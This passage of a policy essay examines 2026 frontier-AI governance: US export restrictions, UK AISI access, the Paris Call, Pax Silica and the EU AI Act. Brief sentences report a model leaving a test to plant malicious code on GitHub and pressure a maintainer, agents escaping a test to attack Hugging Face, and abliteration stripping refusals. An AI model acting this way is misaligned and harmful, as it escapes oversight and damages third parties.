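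Most of the Centre's advice was not new, and it came out about two weeks after the model did. But a specific warning based on the government's own tests is more likely than a developer's announcement to persuade a company to act. OpenAI said it had released the model with stricter safeguards than the version AISI tested. OpenAI may have planned those safeguards anyway, so they do not prove that AISI changed the product.

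### The American case for going first

The American government gave two main security reasons for controlling access. In June it worried that foreign military or intelligence services, particularly in China and Russia, might misuse the models. In September it wanted to secure American systems before partners received models that could attack those systems. CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

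The June order dealt poorly with the first risk. It covered British officials and Anthropic's own engineers as well as Chinese spies, and it led to Americans losing access too. In a letter quoted in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, a group of security specialists wrote that the models' abilities were far from unique and that removing the models mainly hurt defenders. They named GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi among the alternatives.

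Once the government believed that a model available to hundreds of millions of people was unsafe, it had little time to design a narrower order. But a short suspension while experts checked the jailbreak would have been easier to defend than an order without a stated reason or an end date.

The September argument is stronger. A model that finds unknown flaws in common software gives a temporary advantage to whoever has it first, and the US government runs many systems. AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, which suggests the advantage might last about that long. Early testing for a few weeks could therefore matter, although it would not keep the ability from adversaries for long.

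AISI's record also partly supports American caution. During one of its tests in July, Mythos 5 left the simulated task and tried to insert malicious code into a real software project on GitHub, inventing identities to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The attack failed, and AISI published an account of it and changed its security. American developers had similar accidents in their own tests, however, so the incident is a reason for every tester to be more careful rather than to exclude the British one in particular.

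Wanting to go first also doesn't explain why AISI had to wait until after the launch. Private American organisations were using Mythos 5.1 while a close ally's testing institute could not examine it. If American agencies needed 30 days, Anthropic could have given AISI the model on day 31 and launched it later. CAISI and AISI could also have tested it at the same time, as they had with o1. They were still working together in July 2026, when they jointly assessed a Chinese model.

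### What firmer rights would have changed

**A contract with the developer** would have done little in June, because Anthropic could not lawfully have supplied a British customer or AISI without a licence, whatever it had promised. It might have provided refunds or a substitute model. In September a contract could have been more useful, because the White House had only made a request. If Anthropic had owed AISI the model, it would have had a legal reason to refuse, and the government would have had to issue a public order or drop the request. But a developer's lawyers would probably insist on an exception for government objections, which would remove most of the benefit.

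A treaty could have required the United States to consult its allies before cutting them off, or exempted their governments from the licence. Even a few days' notice in June would have let hospitals and security teams move to other models. The treaty would probably have contained an exception for national security, so the American government could still have acted in an emergency, but it would have had to give its allies a reason, which Lutnick did not give even to Anthropic.

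A treaty could have guaranteed that AISI would test models at the same time as CAISI. The two institutes' 2024 agreement on sharing access did not prevent the September request, so a new agreement would need to bind the White House as well as the institutes. A later American law could still override it, as the McMahon Act of 1946 overrode wartime agreements to share nuclear research with Britain.

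An American law would have made the largest difference in June, because it could have bound the official who issued the order. Congress could have required evidence, a review by other departments, a time limit and a way to appeal. Anthropic wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law. But such rules would have protected foreign users only incidentally unless Congress had also exempted allies. A law could also make things worse for AISI by turning September's request into a permanent requirement.

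British law could make early testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. AISI would then no longer depend on goodwill for early testing of products like Fable 5, which developers want to sell there. This would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain, or in June, when there was nothing left to sell. A strict rule might also lead developers to launch later in Britain than elsewhere.

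Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should depend less on early access. It could set requirements for British companies that test AI, and do research on verification, which they consider underdeveloped. That would keep the institute useful if access were interrupted again, and other governments might still want its help. But this work would not replace testing unreleased models with their safeguards off, which still requires the developer's consent and, in practice, the US government's.

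## The Paris Call: states and companies sign the same text

In October 2026 Britain regained early access to American models after lobbying Washington on its own. By then other governments had begun to act together. On 21 September leaders from several continents had published a joint appeal for control of frontier models. On 9 November six states, ten companies and four civil society organisations signed a declaration known as the Paris Call.

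### The call from Finland and Norway

Finland's President, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's Prime Minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the September appeal as world leaders gathered at the United Nations in New York. AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. The leaders also wanted governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region had access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They wanted UN members to explore creating an international institution for frontier AI.

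The appeal opened with 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also gives 20 countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists 21 a day later. Another government may have joined overnight, or the higher figure may count Finland twice.

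The supporters included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. The list therefore lacked the home countries of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and of their Chinese competitors.

Singapore's Prime Minister, Lawrence Wong, said he wanted his country to benefit from AI, but that the risks crossed borders and so required international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Unlike Amodei earlier that month, the leaders did not ask developers to slow down.

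The new institution would set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when a model crossed an agreed threshold of capability. News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared it to the IAEA. Bringing states together in time would probably be the hardest part. Someone would have to measure what an unreleased model could do and get the result to the institution before the release. The measurement would require either the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it. The leaders did not say what the states could do once they met. If they could only talk, the developer might release the model while they were still meeting.

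The appeal creates no agency, sets no thresholds and requires no tests (Hindustan Times, 2026). It also leaves open who would belong to the institution, who would pay for it and how its members would vote. The United States might refuse to join if each country had one vote, but if it had a veto, as it does in the UN Security Council, it could protect its own developers.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea and encouraged experts from developers and safety institutes to work with the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first thematic brief the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The panel could help states choose thresholds, though reviewing evidence is much easier than inspecting a developer.

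Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that governments think they are losing control of a technology when they are losing control of companies, which could carry on for years while diplomats negotiated. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against computer attacks, with prison sentences or fines in the billions. The risk of such a delay is a good reason not to wait for a UN institution. But Kenya cannot enforce American law, so its government would still depend on what the United States and the EU chose to do.

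### Who signed in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron had not joined the September appeal. On 9 November he brought together about 50 people, in person and by video, to continue the discussions begun at the G7 lunch in Évian. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), executives from seven companies took part. Some early reports therefore gave seven as the number of companies behind the declaration. The official list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has ten, so some companies apparently signed without sending an executive.

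| Type | Signatories |
|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| American companies | Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Other companies | Black Forest Labs (Germany), Cohere (Canada), Domyn (Italy), Mistral AI (France), Sakana AI (Japan), Synthesia (Britain) |
| Civil society | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI |

Five of the six states had also backed the September appeal, so France was the only new one. The other 15 countries from September, including Germany, Australia and Singapore, are missing from the Paris list, as is the European Commission.

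The companies that signed have varied businesses. Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and Hugging Face mainly hosts models that others have built. Only Mistral and Cohere are based in states that signed. OpenAI and Anthropic, the most important corporate signatories, are subject to the government of the United States, which did not sign.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has a different list of signatories, published a day later. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the states, and omits Sakana AI and all the civil society organisations. But Japan's government said it had not signed. According to the French presidency, the leaders who attended came from the same nine states that are on the Dutch list, so Dutch officials may have copied the attendance list by mistake. Stanciuc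 (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, still counted six states that evening. Britain and Sierra Leone probably also attended without signing, although the evidence is weaker for them than for Japan.

### What the signatories promised

| Subject | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation framework | Governments, researchers and developers | One another | To establish it, building on existing frameworks |
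| Test results | All signatories | The public | Non-sensitive findings in a standard format and a shared repository |
| Outside testing | Developers | Qualified independent evaluators | Support for their work, where appropriate |
| Known risks | Developers | Nobody named, presumably the public | Disclosure of what models can do, their limits and their risks |
| Shutdown | Developers | Nobody named | Mechanisms to restrict, pause or stop models |
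| Warnings | All signatories | One another | Information about serious incidents |
| Whistleblowers | Governments | Employees and others | Secure and confidential channels |
| Liability | Governments | People harmed, and companies | Recognition that the law needs to be clearer |

In September the leaders had asked for mandatory testing. Seven weeks later, five of the same governments signed a text in which developers promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing practices. A developer could probably keep that promise by continuing what it already did. The wording would hardly have required Anthropic to give AISI early access to Mythos 5.1. The most likely reason for the change is that developers had to agree to the Paris text, but Macron may also have hoped that a softer version would attract the United States.

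The promise to publish test results is more useful. Governments that want to compare two models often have to rely on different tests chosen by different companies. A common format and a public repository would help, especially in countries without a testing institute. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an existing network of government institutes, could do much of the technical work. However, the signatories did not agree on who decides which findings are sensitive. Governments most need the results about cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are also the results developers have the best reasons to withhold.

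On accountability, the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". This commitment requires nothing of a company where the authority has set no standard. The White House accord created no new legal requirements for OpenAI or Anthropic. Mistral is in a different position because the European Union has its own AI law.

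In the declaration, policymakers only "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. ABC Color overstated this when it reported that they had committed themselves to clarifying responsibility. If an American model caused a blackout in Norway, the declaration would not help a Norwegian court decide who should pay.

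The shutdown promise covers training and internal use as well as released models. This coverage matters because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had escaped from a test. Both companies have now signed the declaration, but it does not specify when a developer must use its shutdown mechanism, and it gives no government the right to order a shutdown. BetaKit, a Canadian technology site, overstated the promise when it wrote that the companies had committed to shutting down their systems when things go wrong.

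The shutdown promise also covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes models that people have downloaded. Several signatories publish their models' weights. For these models, developers only acknowledge the danger that someone will remove the safeguards. One method is abliteration, which edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

The section on warnings opens with a commitment to share information, but the details are vaguer. The signatories see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in telling one another promptly about serious ones. They will also explore whether a "cooperation mechanism would help". A company that finds its AI agents inside a foreign hospital's network has no deadline for giving a warning and no designated office to call. The incident channel between the United States and China at least connects two specific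 governments.

The governments' clearest promise is that whistleblowers should be able to report serious risks without fear of retaliation. An OpenAI engineer in San Francisco could presumably write to a French or Norwegian office, but American law would determine whether OpenAI could fire her for it. The promise therefore protects people who work in the six states most.

### Who decides whether a company has complied

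The Paris Call has no secretariat and no voting rule. The signatories set no timetable, no date for another meeting, no duty to report on their progress and no sanctions. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement also lacked a timetable and sanctions.

If Norway thought OpenAI had broken a promise, it could complain in public, but no joint body would hear the case. National authorities would oversee compliance with safety standards, which for OpenAI means the American government. Independent evaluators might discover a breach, but they would need the company's cooperation to look for one. Nobody has the job of checking the promises that do not depend on national standards, such as building shutdown mechanisms.

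Treaties usually have a depositary, a government or organisation that keeps the official text and the list of parties. The Paris Call has none, which seems to have caused problems almost immediately. Its published versions differ in both wording and signatories. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version does not. The omission has little practical effect because nobody can enforce the declaration, but in a treaty it could matter a great deal whether the parties had agreed to let anyone verify their claims.

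The White House accord is clearer about who should check that promises are kept, because the companies that signed it promised to hire auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents, so their auditors could in principle examine the Paris promises too. The auditors would report their results to the companies' own boards, not to the governments that signed in Paris.

### What became of the Seoul commitments

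Developers had made similar promises before. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the Paris Call mentions as part of its groundwork. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model it could not keep below that level.

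The Seoul commitments therefore had a deadline and a condition for stopping, which the Paris Call lacks. They also covered more of the leading developers. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments but not the Paris Call. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed both.

Most of the best-known developers had published a framework by early 2025, but some signatories missed the deadline. Each company chose its own limits, judged whether it had reached them, and could rewrite the framework later. Outside researchers compared the frameworks and criticised the weak ones, but could not make the companies improve them.

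Still, the deadline let critics easily check whether a company had published a framework, even if it was hard to tell whether the framework made its models safer. The planned repository could provide a similar test for the Paris Call, but without a deadline, a signatory that has published nothing can always say it is still working.

According to ABC Color, the French presidency said the declaration was the first to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. This claim is too strong, given that companies had already made a pledge in Seoul, but there they made it separately, whereas in Paris several governments signed the same text as the companies. In principle, this could make it more embarrassing for a company to break a promise, since it made that promise directly to heads of government. Companies can also point to a promise from the governments, which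 accepted that developers need legal certainty.

### Those who attended but did not sign

Japan's Prime Minister, Sanae Takaichi, joined online and warned that people could lose control of frontier AI. She called for international cooperation, but her government did not sign. Its chief spokesman, Minoru Kihara, said Japan was still considering its response and should not prejudge any particular approach, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). Takaichi had told the meeting that there were several possible ways to oversee AI. She also promoted the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started in the G7 in 2023, and said Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon.

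Lack of time may also help explain why so many of September's supporters were missing, though France may not have invited all of them. According to the Jiji Press report *高市首相、ＡＩ対応で国際連携呼び掛け*, Kihara said France had sent its invitation late in the previous week. A government that received it on a Thursday or Friday had only a few days to clear a declaration with its ministries before Monday's meeting.

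Andy Burnham, the British Prime Minister, took part remotely and offered AISI's expertise. Britain's absence from the list is more surprising than Japan's, because AISI already does the kind of testing the signatories want. Burnham may have preferred to save his support for an agreement that Britain would lead. He also had a reason not to annoy Washington, which had restored AISI's access only a month earlier. Three days after the meeting, Britain agreed a separate statement with Norway on AI security and international governance, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

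Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion for the United States, which did not sign either and so accepted no duties. The government also kept its power over the American companies that did sign. If it issued another export order like the one in June, Anthropic would have to obey, whatever the company had promised in Paris about sharing information.

China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had been willing to sign the White House accord, so they don't object to every voluntary promise, but they have made no commitment to the six states in Paris. The planned repository will have little information about the two companies' models unless they contribute voluntarily or others test the public versions.

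### What Sierra Leone and civil society gained

Sierra Leone's leader attended the same meeting as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is rare for a country of its size and income. The September appeal had included Kenya and South Africa, but no companies. Meeting with governments and companies together gave Sierra Leone a chance to raise its concerns before governments had settled the common tests.

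A concrete gain is harder to find in the text. The signatories hope that existing networks will make evaluation methods and results more accessible to countries in different regions. If the repository works, officials in Freetown could read test results without paying for an institute, but because it would be public, they could do so even if their leader had not attended. The declaration contains no money for training or computing power, and gives no country a right to have a model tested in its own languages. The September appeal was somewhat better on this point, since its supporters wanted every region to have access to scientific capacity as well as results.

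The official list includes the civil society organisations. LawZero is the AI safety organisation of computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Ifri is a French institute for international relations. The text also lists researchers, alongside governments and developers, among the parties that will establish the common evaluation framework, which could give the organisations a claim to help write it.

Some of the four organisations might hope to become the "qualified independent evaluators" whose work developers have promised to support. But the declaration does not define "qualified", so for now the developer can choose who counts. An organisation that needs a company's permission to test its models may also find it awkward to criticise that company. The Dutch government left all four off its list, so even their status as signatories seems rather informal.

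### The objection that the text lacks force

Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no shared risk limits, and reports a complaint from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) that the declaration lacked enforcement power. CeSIA had earlier helped to organise a campaign for international "red lines", things that no AI system should be allowed to do.

A shared limit might be a certain level of ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Any developer whose model reached it would have to stop until the safeguards were good enough, and an outsider could check whether the developer had complied. The Paris Call provides for common tests but attaches no consequence to the results. If two developers' models got the same alarming score, one developer could release its model and the other could withhold its own without either breaking the declaration.

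The best argument for the declaration is that states and companies signed it. A text with shared limits would have taken longer and probably attracted fewer companies. The declaration lets willing parties agree on a test format now and others join later. Intelsat also began with a willing group and added members over time. Common methods could also make a later agreement on limits easier, because states can't enforce a limit until they agree on how to measure it.

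Unlike the signatories in Paris, however, Intelsat's founders included the leading state, shared the costs and set a date for reopening the rules. A voluntary text can also do harm if governments use it as a reason to delay legislation. That risk seems modest here, since the text refers repeatedly to national authorities and the need for clearer law. But CeSIA's objection holds for now, because developers that signed on 9 November did not immediately have to change any decision.

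### Routes to a permanent body

Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker a global agreement on AI in 2027. The G20's advantage over the September appeal and the Paris Call is that it includes both the United States and China. Of its 21 members, only Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa, Türkiye and the European Union were represented among the September appeal's signatories. Canada and France were the only G20 members to sign the Paris Call.

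The G20 has also created a body with a permanent staff, the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. A similar board for AI could collect incident reports and compare national rules, but it could not overrule a member.

However, the G20 works by consensus, so any member could weaken the text or refuse it. Britain would have about a year to reach agreement before the presidency, and control of the agenda, passed to another country. Because the White House opposes worldwide governance of AI, Burnham's chances may depend on whether the talks between the United States and China produce something that other countries can join, such as a common way to report incidents.

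A UN institution could include far more countries, among them Sierra Leone, which has no seat of its own in the G20. The General Assembly could create a forum or an advisory body by majority vote, but it could not force a developer to open its files. Inspections would require a treaty, which would bind only the states that joined. A letter from about 400 scientists in October added to the support for a permanent body, but an effective one would need American and Chinese consent.

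The two routes could be combined. The G20 could agree on incident reports and common tests among the countries with the most advanced AI, and a UN body could then give everyone else access to the results and a say in later changes. Smaller states would again be joining a system that others had designed, but they would at least have a permanent place to object to it.

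## Chip suppliers and the European Union: influence without a seat

American developers depend on chips that nobody can make without foreign machines and materials, and they want customers in Europe. A government with no part in their decisions could therefore influence them by withholding something they need or by keeping a model out of its market. In 2026 the Netherlands and other chip suppliers joined an American supply-chain alliance, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI law against developers.

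### Who makes the parts

The American technology industry relies on Europe, Japan and South Korea for lithography machines, optics, measuring equipment, wafers, chemicals and memory, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). It also relies on Taiwan's chip factories.

| Place | Hard-to-replace part | What weakens its leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Machines that print the finest circuits | Machines already in factories keep working |
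| Taiwan | Factories for advanced chips | Taiwan needs American protection |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | An American company, Micron, also makes it |
| Japan | Wafers, chemicals and production equipment | Customers can build up stocks or find substitutes |
| Germany | Mirrors and lasers for the Dutch machines | They reach chipmakers only through the Dutch machines |

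The Dutch company ASML probably has the strongest position. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which no chipmaker can do without if it wants to print the smallest circuit patterns, as IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) explains. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto silicon with a light-sensitive coating. The shorter the wavelength, the finer the pattern:

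smallest feature = *k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine can focus, and *k* depends on the manufacturing process. With *k* at 0.3, an EUV machine with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33 can print features of about 12 nanometres. The best older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, can print features of about 43 nanometres. A factory can print finer patterns with a DUV machine by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. ASML's older machines therefore matter to the American government too.

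Suppose the Dutch government stopped ASML's exports until OpenAI agreed to let European experts test its models early. ASML doesn't sell to OpenAI, so the ban would first hurt its customers, chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. They would keep using the machines they had, so the supply of chips would still grow, but more slowly. Refusing spare parts and maintenance would have a faster effect. But OpenAI's competitors would also run short of chips, so OpenAI would not fall behind them, and ASML would lose nearly all its income, because only 1 percent of its revenue comes from Europe.

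The United States could also retaliate against ASML directly. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, and Brookings notes that American export rules already cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with American technology.

In practice, Washington has been trying to control Dutch exports. The Netherlands spent much of 2026 defending its right to decide who could buy ASML's machines, perhaps the most valuable in the supply chain. The proposed MATCH Act would restrict ASML's sales and servicing of DUV machines in China. On 23 June, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, the American supply-chain alliance, in the same week that he lobbied in Washington against the bill (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, 2026). The lobbying had not stopped the bill by December,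 when Congress was adding it to its annual defence legislation (IO+, *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition*, 2026).

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is a US-led partnership covering the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Seven countries, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed its first declaration in December 2025. The declaration was non-binding, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence*. Germany, Greece and the EU joined on the same day as the Netherlands, and there were 24 signatories by September 2026.

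Jacob Helberg, the American official behind the alliance, argued that no existing group was designed to manage the AI economy. According to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*, he presented Pax Silica as an alternative to projects such as the UN's Global Digital Compact, and he thought the compact's emphasis on "digital sovereignty" encouraged countries to duplicate each other's investments.

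On 15 November 2026 ten members also signed the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Britain. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the declaration in full. The signatories agreed that they should protect critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy and communications networks, and sensitive technologies that would give a hostile actor a military advantage or undue economic leverage. These technologies include software, knowledge and the means of production. The signatories called protecting both categories "a shared endeavor" but set no penalties or deadlines.

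They also resolved to form working groups. The five proposed groups would deal with:

- policies that favour innovation;
- the use of AI in important industries;
- cooperation along the supply chain;
- "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs;
- the security and resilience of AI.

The American government now calls AI "super intelligence", so the text uses that term, with a footnote for members that prefer "AI". Delegates discussed what the groups could achieve in the next six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) by WAM, the UAE state news agency.

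Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands was among the ten. Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign within days, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*, and A News added the European Commission to the list. It is unclear whether any of the four signed. No news report seems to have announced a signature, although a late one might not have attracted much attention.

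### What the suppliers received

The San Francisco Declaration gives its signatories no say over frontier models. In the preamble they recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but none of them promises to provide it. The group on AI security might discuss who may use a model, or when Washington should consult its partners before restricting one, but nothing in the group's name commits it to discussing either.

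Two of the shared aims could even reduce the suppliers' leverage. The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" by diversifying their supplies, and a supplier has less leverage over an American chipmaker that can buy the same material elsewhere. They also want to coordinate against economic coercion. They presumably had China in mind, but the principle would also make it harder for a member to justify threatening to withhold its own exports from the United States.

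Events in the summer had already shown that membership in Pax Silica offered little protection. Britain, Japan and South Korea had been members for six months when the American export order cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. The EU and several European governments joined while those restrictions were still in force (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). Washington lifted the controls a week later but did not give the alliance as a reason.

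The UAE asked more specifically for a role in making the rules, not just an exemption from them. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, told Axios that trusted partners should be "included in the process", so that countries applied similar standards instead of having controls imposed on them.

Less than two weeks after that interview, the United States did lift its restrictions on sending advanced AI chips to the UAE, putting it in the same favoured category as long-standing NATO allies, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. This was a large gain for a country that makes no advanced chips but has money, energy and an agreement to host a vast American-Emirati data centre campus. But the gain was limited to hardware. When Sharaf signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, the text still contained no process for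 including the UAE in decisions about models.

In July, an EU delegation was in the United States to plan a dialogue on technology, which the EU expected to cover frontier models as well as chips. The European Commission was also negotiating with Anthropic for access to its restricted Mythos model, and already had access to a cyber model from OpenAI. Such access helps a government defend computer systems but does not let it object to a model's release.

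A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian developer Cohere, told Axios that governments would join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so it would benefit if governments built around American technology.

### What makes a threat to withhold supplies credible

A supplier's threat is credible if carrying it out would hurt the supplier less than dropping its demand. The Netherlands might highly value a seat on a body that oversees frontier AI, but probably not enough to lose ASML's main customers. The threat is weaker still if the other side can retaliate. Brookings lists several options for Washington, including new licence conditions on AI chips, stricter terms for cloud services, tariffs on semiconductors and pressure through security relationships.

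Taiwan's dependence on American protection would probably undermine any threat to withhold chips. Ahmad's *Middle powers' unconvincing new statecraft* describes Taiwan and Israel as totally dependent on the United States for their security. Taiwan could do great damage by closing its chip factories to American customers, but it would risk losing its main protector, so hardly anyone would believe the threat.

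Withholding also encourages the customer to find another supplier. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, which responded by building up its own supply. EUV machines would be much harder to copy than chemicals. But a Dutch embargo would give the United States, Japan and China a strong reason to try, and ASML could lose some future customers even if the attempt failed.

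China's control of rare earths, a group of metals that advanced industries need, is a more credible source of pressure. China has already restricted exports of them, and it does not rely on American soldiers for its defence. Korea JoongAng Daily expected Trump and Xi's talks in Shenzhen that November to centre on a possible exchange of Chinese rare earths for American AI technology. A rival could therefore get Washington to bargain over AI technology by means that would be too dangerous for an ally.

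Allies might do better to offer help than to make threats. The United States wants Dutch help in restricting China's chip industry, and the Netherlands could ask for a right to be consulted about model restrictions in return. The Netherlands would lose little if the Americans refused, and it would not have to stop supplying its allies. This is one reason the MATCH Act matters so much to the Dutch. If the United States could impose the restrictions by itself, it would no longer need to give the Netherlands anything in return for its cooperation.

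Brookings warns against using chip supplies to apply pressure at all, because that would provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It hopes that mutual dependence will encourage restraint on both sides. That may already be happening in the chip trade, but mutual dependence did not stop the United States from cutting off its suppliers' access to models in June.

### What the EU can demand

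The EU's leverage comes from its AI Act, which has set duties for new general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the European market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

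Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can demand documents from a developer and test a model itself or through independent experts. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

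The Commission therefore has a right to examine models, whereas AISI depends on developers' consent. But the Act does not make developers wait for approval before release, so the Commission might not start examining a model until millions of people are using it.

The details of compliance are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, took comments from nearly 1,000 participants, and held separate workshops with the developers. Companies the Code would cover could argue over its wording before it was final, as could academics and campaigners. Under the safety chapter, each developer sets its own limits for acceptable risk and justifies them to the Commission's AI Office. It also reports to the Office on each new model, normally by the time of release.

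Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the original list of signatories. Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

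### How Italy changed ChatGPT

The clearest example of European rules changing a developer's conduct predates the AI Act. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It relied on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and objected, among other things, that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT in Italy.

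The service returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had explained more clearly how it used personal data, added an age check for new Italian users, and created a form that let people in the EU object to the use of their data for training. One national regulator had obtained these changes in about four weeks, and the form also benefited people in countries whose regulators had taken no such step.

Still, these changes cost OpenAI fairly little, and it wanted to keep selling the product. Italy did not alter the model's abilities or delay its release anywhere else. An order to withhold a model worldwide until it was safer would cost a developer far more, and the EU has no authority over what a company sells outside the EU.

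### The limits of a large market

Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed the behaviour of large American technology companies, but calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". The Commission can order a model off the European market but cannot require a developer to offer one there, which was the problem in June 2026, when European users had lost access. A model that Anthropic offers only to American organisations may fall outside the Act.

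A developer can also respond to a rule by withholding its product from Europe. In 2024 Meta refused to license the image-processing versions of Llama 3.2 to individuals and companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use other firms' products that contained them. Meta had earlier given the unpredictability of European regulation as its reason. The more Europe depends on a model, the more European businesses would suffer if it were withheld. But a developer that has spent billions on training would be reluctant to give up one of the world's richest markets for long.

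American pressure also constrains the EU. The Trump administration has criticised the EU's rules since Vice President JD Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit in 2025. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied in July 2026 that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". But the EU could leave the law unchanged and enforce it gently. At the beginning of December, the Commission had held its new powers for only four months, which is little time to investigate a developer, let alone fine one. It is therefore too early to tell how much pressure the Commission will resist.

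Some of the pressure comes from Europe itself. In December, ASML, Airbus, Siemens and five other companies formed a coalition to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese technology. They asked for looser regulation, not subsidies. ASML, which gives Europe its best position in the chip supply chain, is therefore lobbying for fewer European rules, although its complaint goes well beyond the AI Act. It also owns about 11 percent of the French developer Mistral, in which it has invested €1.7 billion.

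### Whether middle powers could combine their strengths

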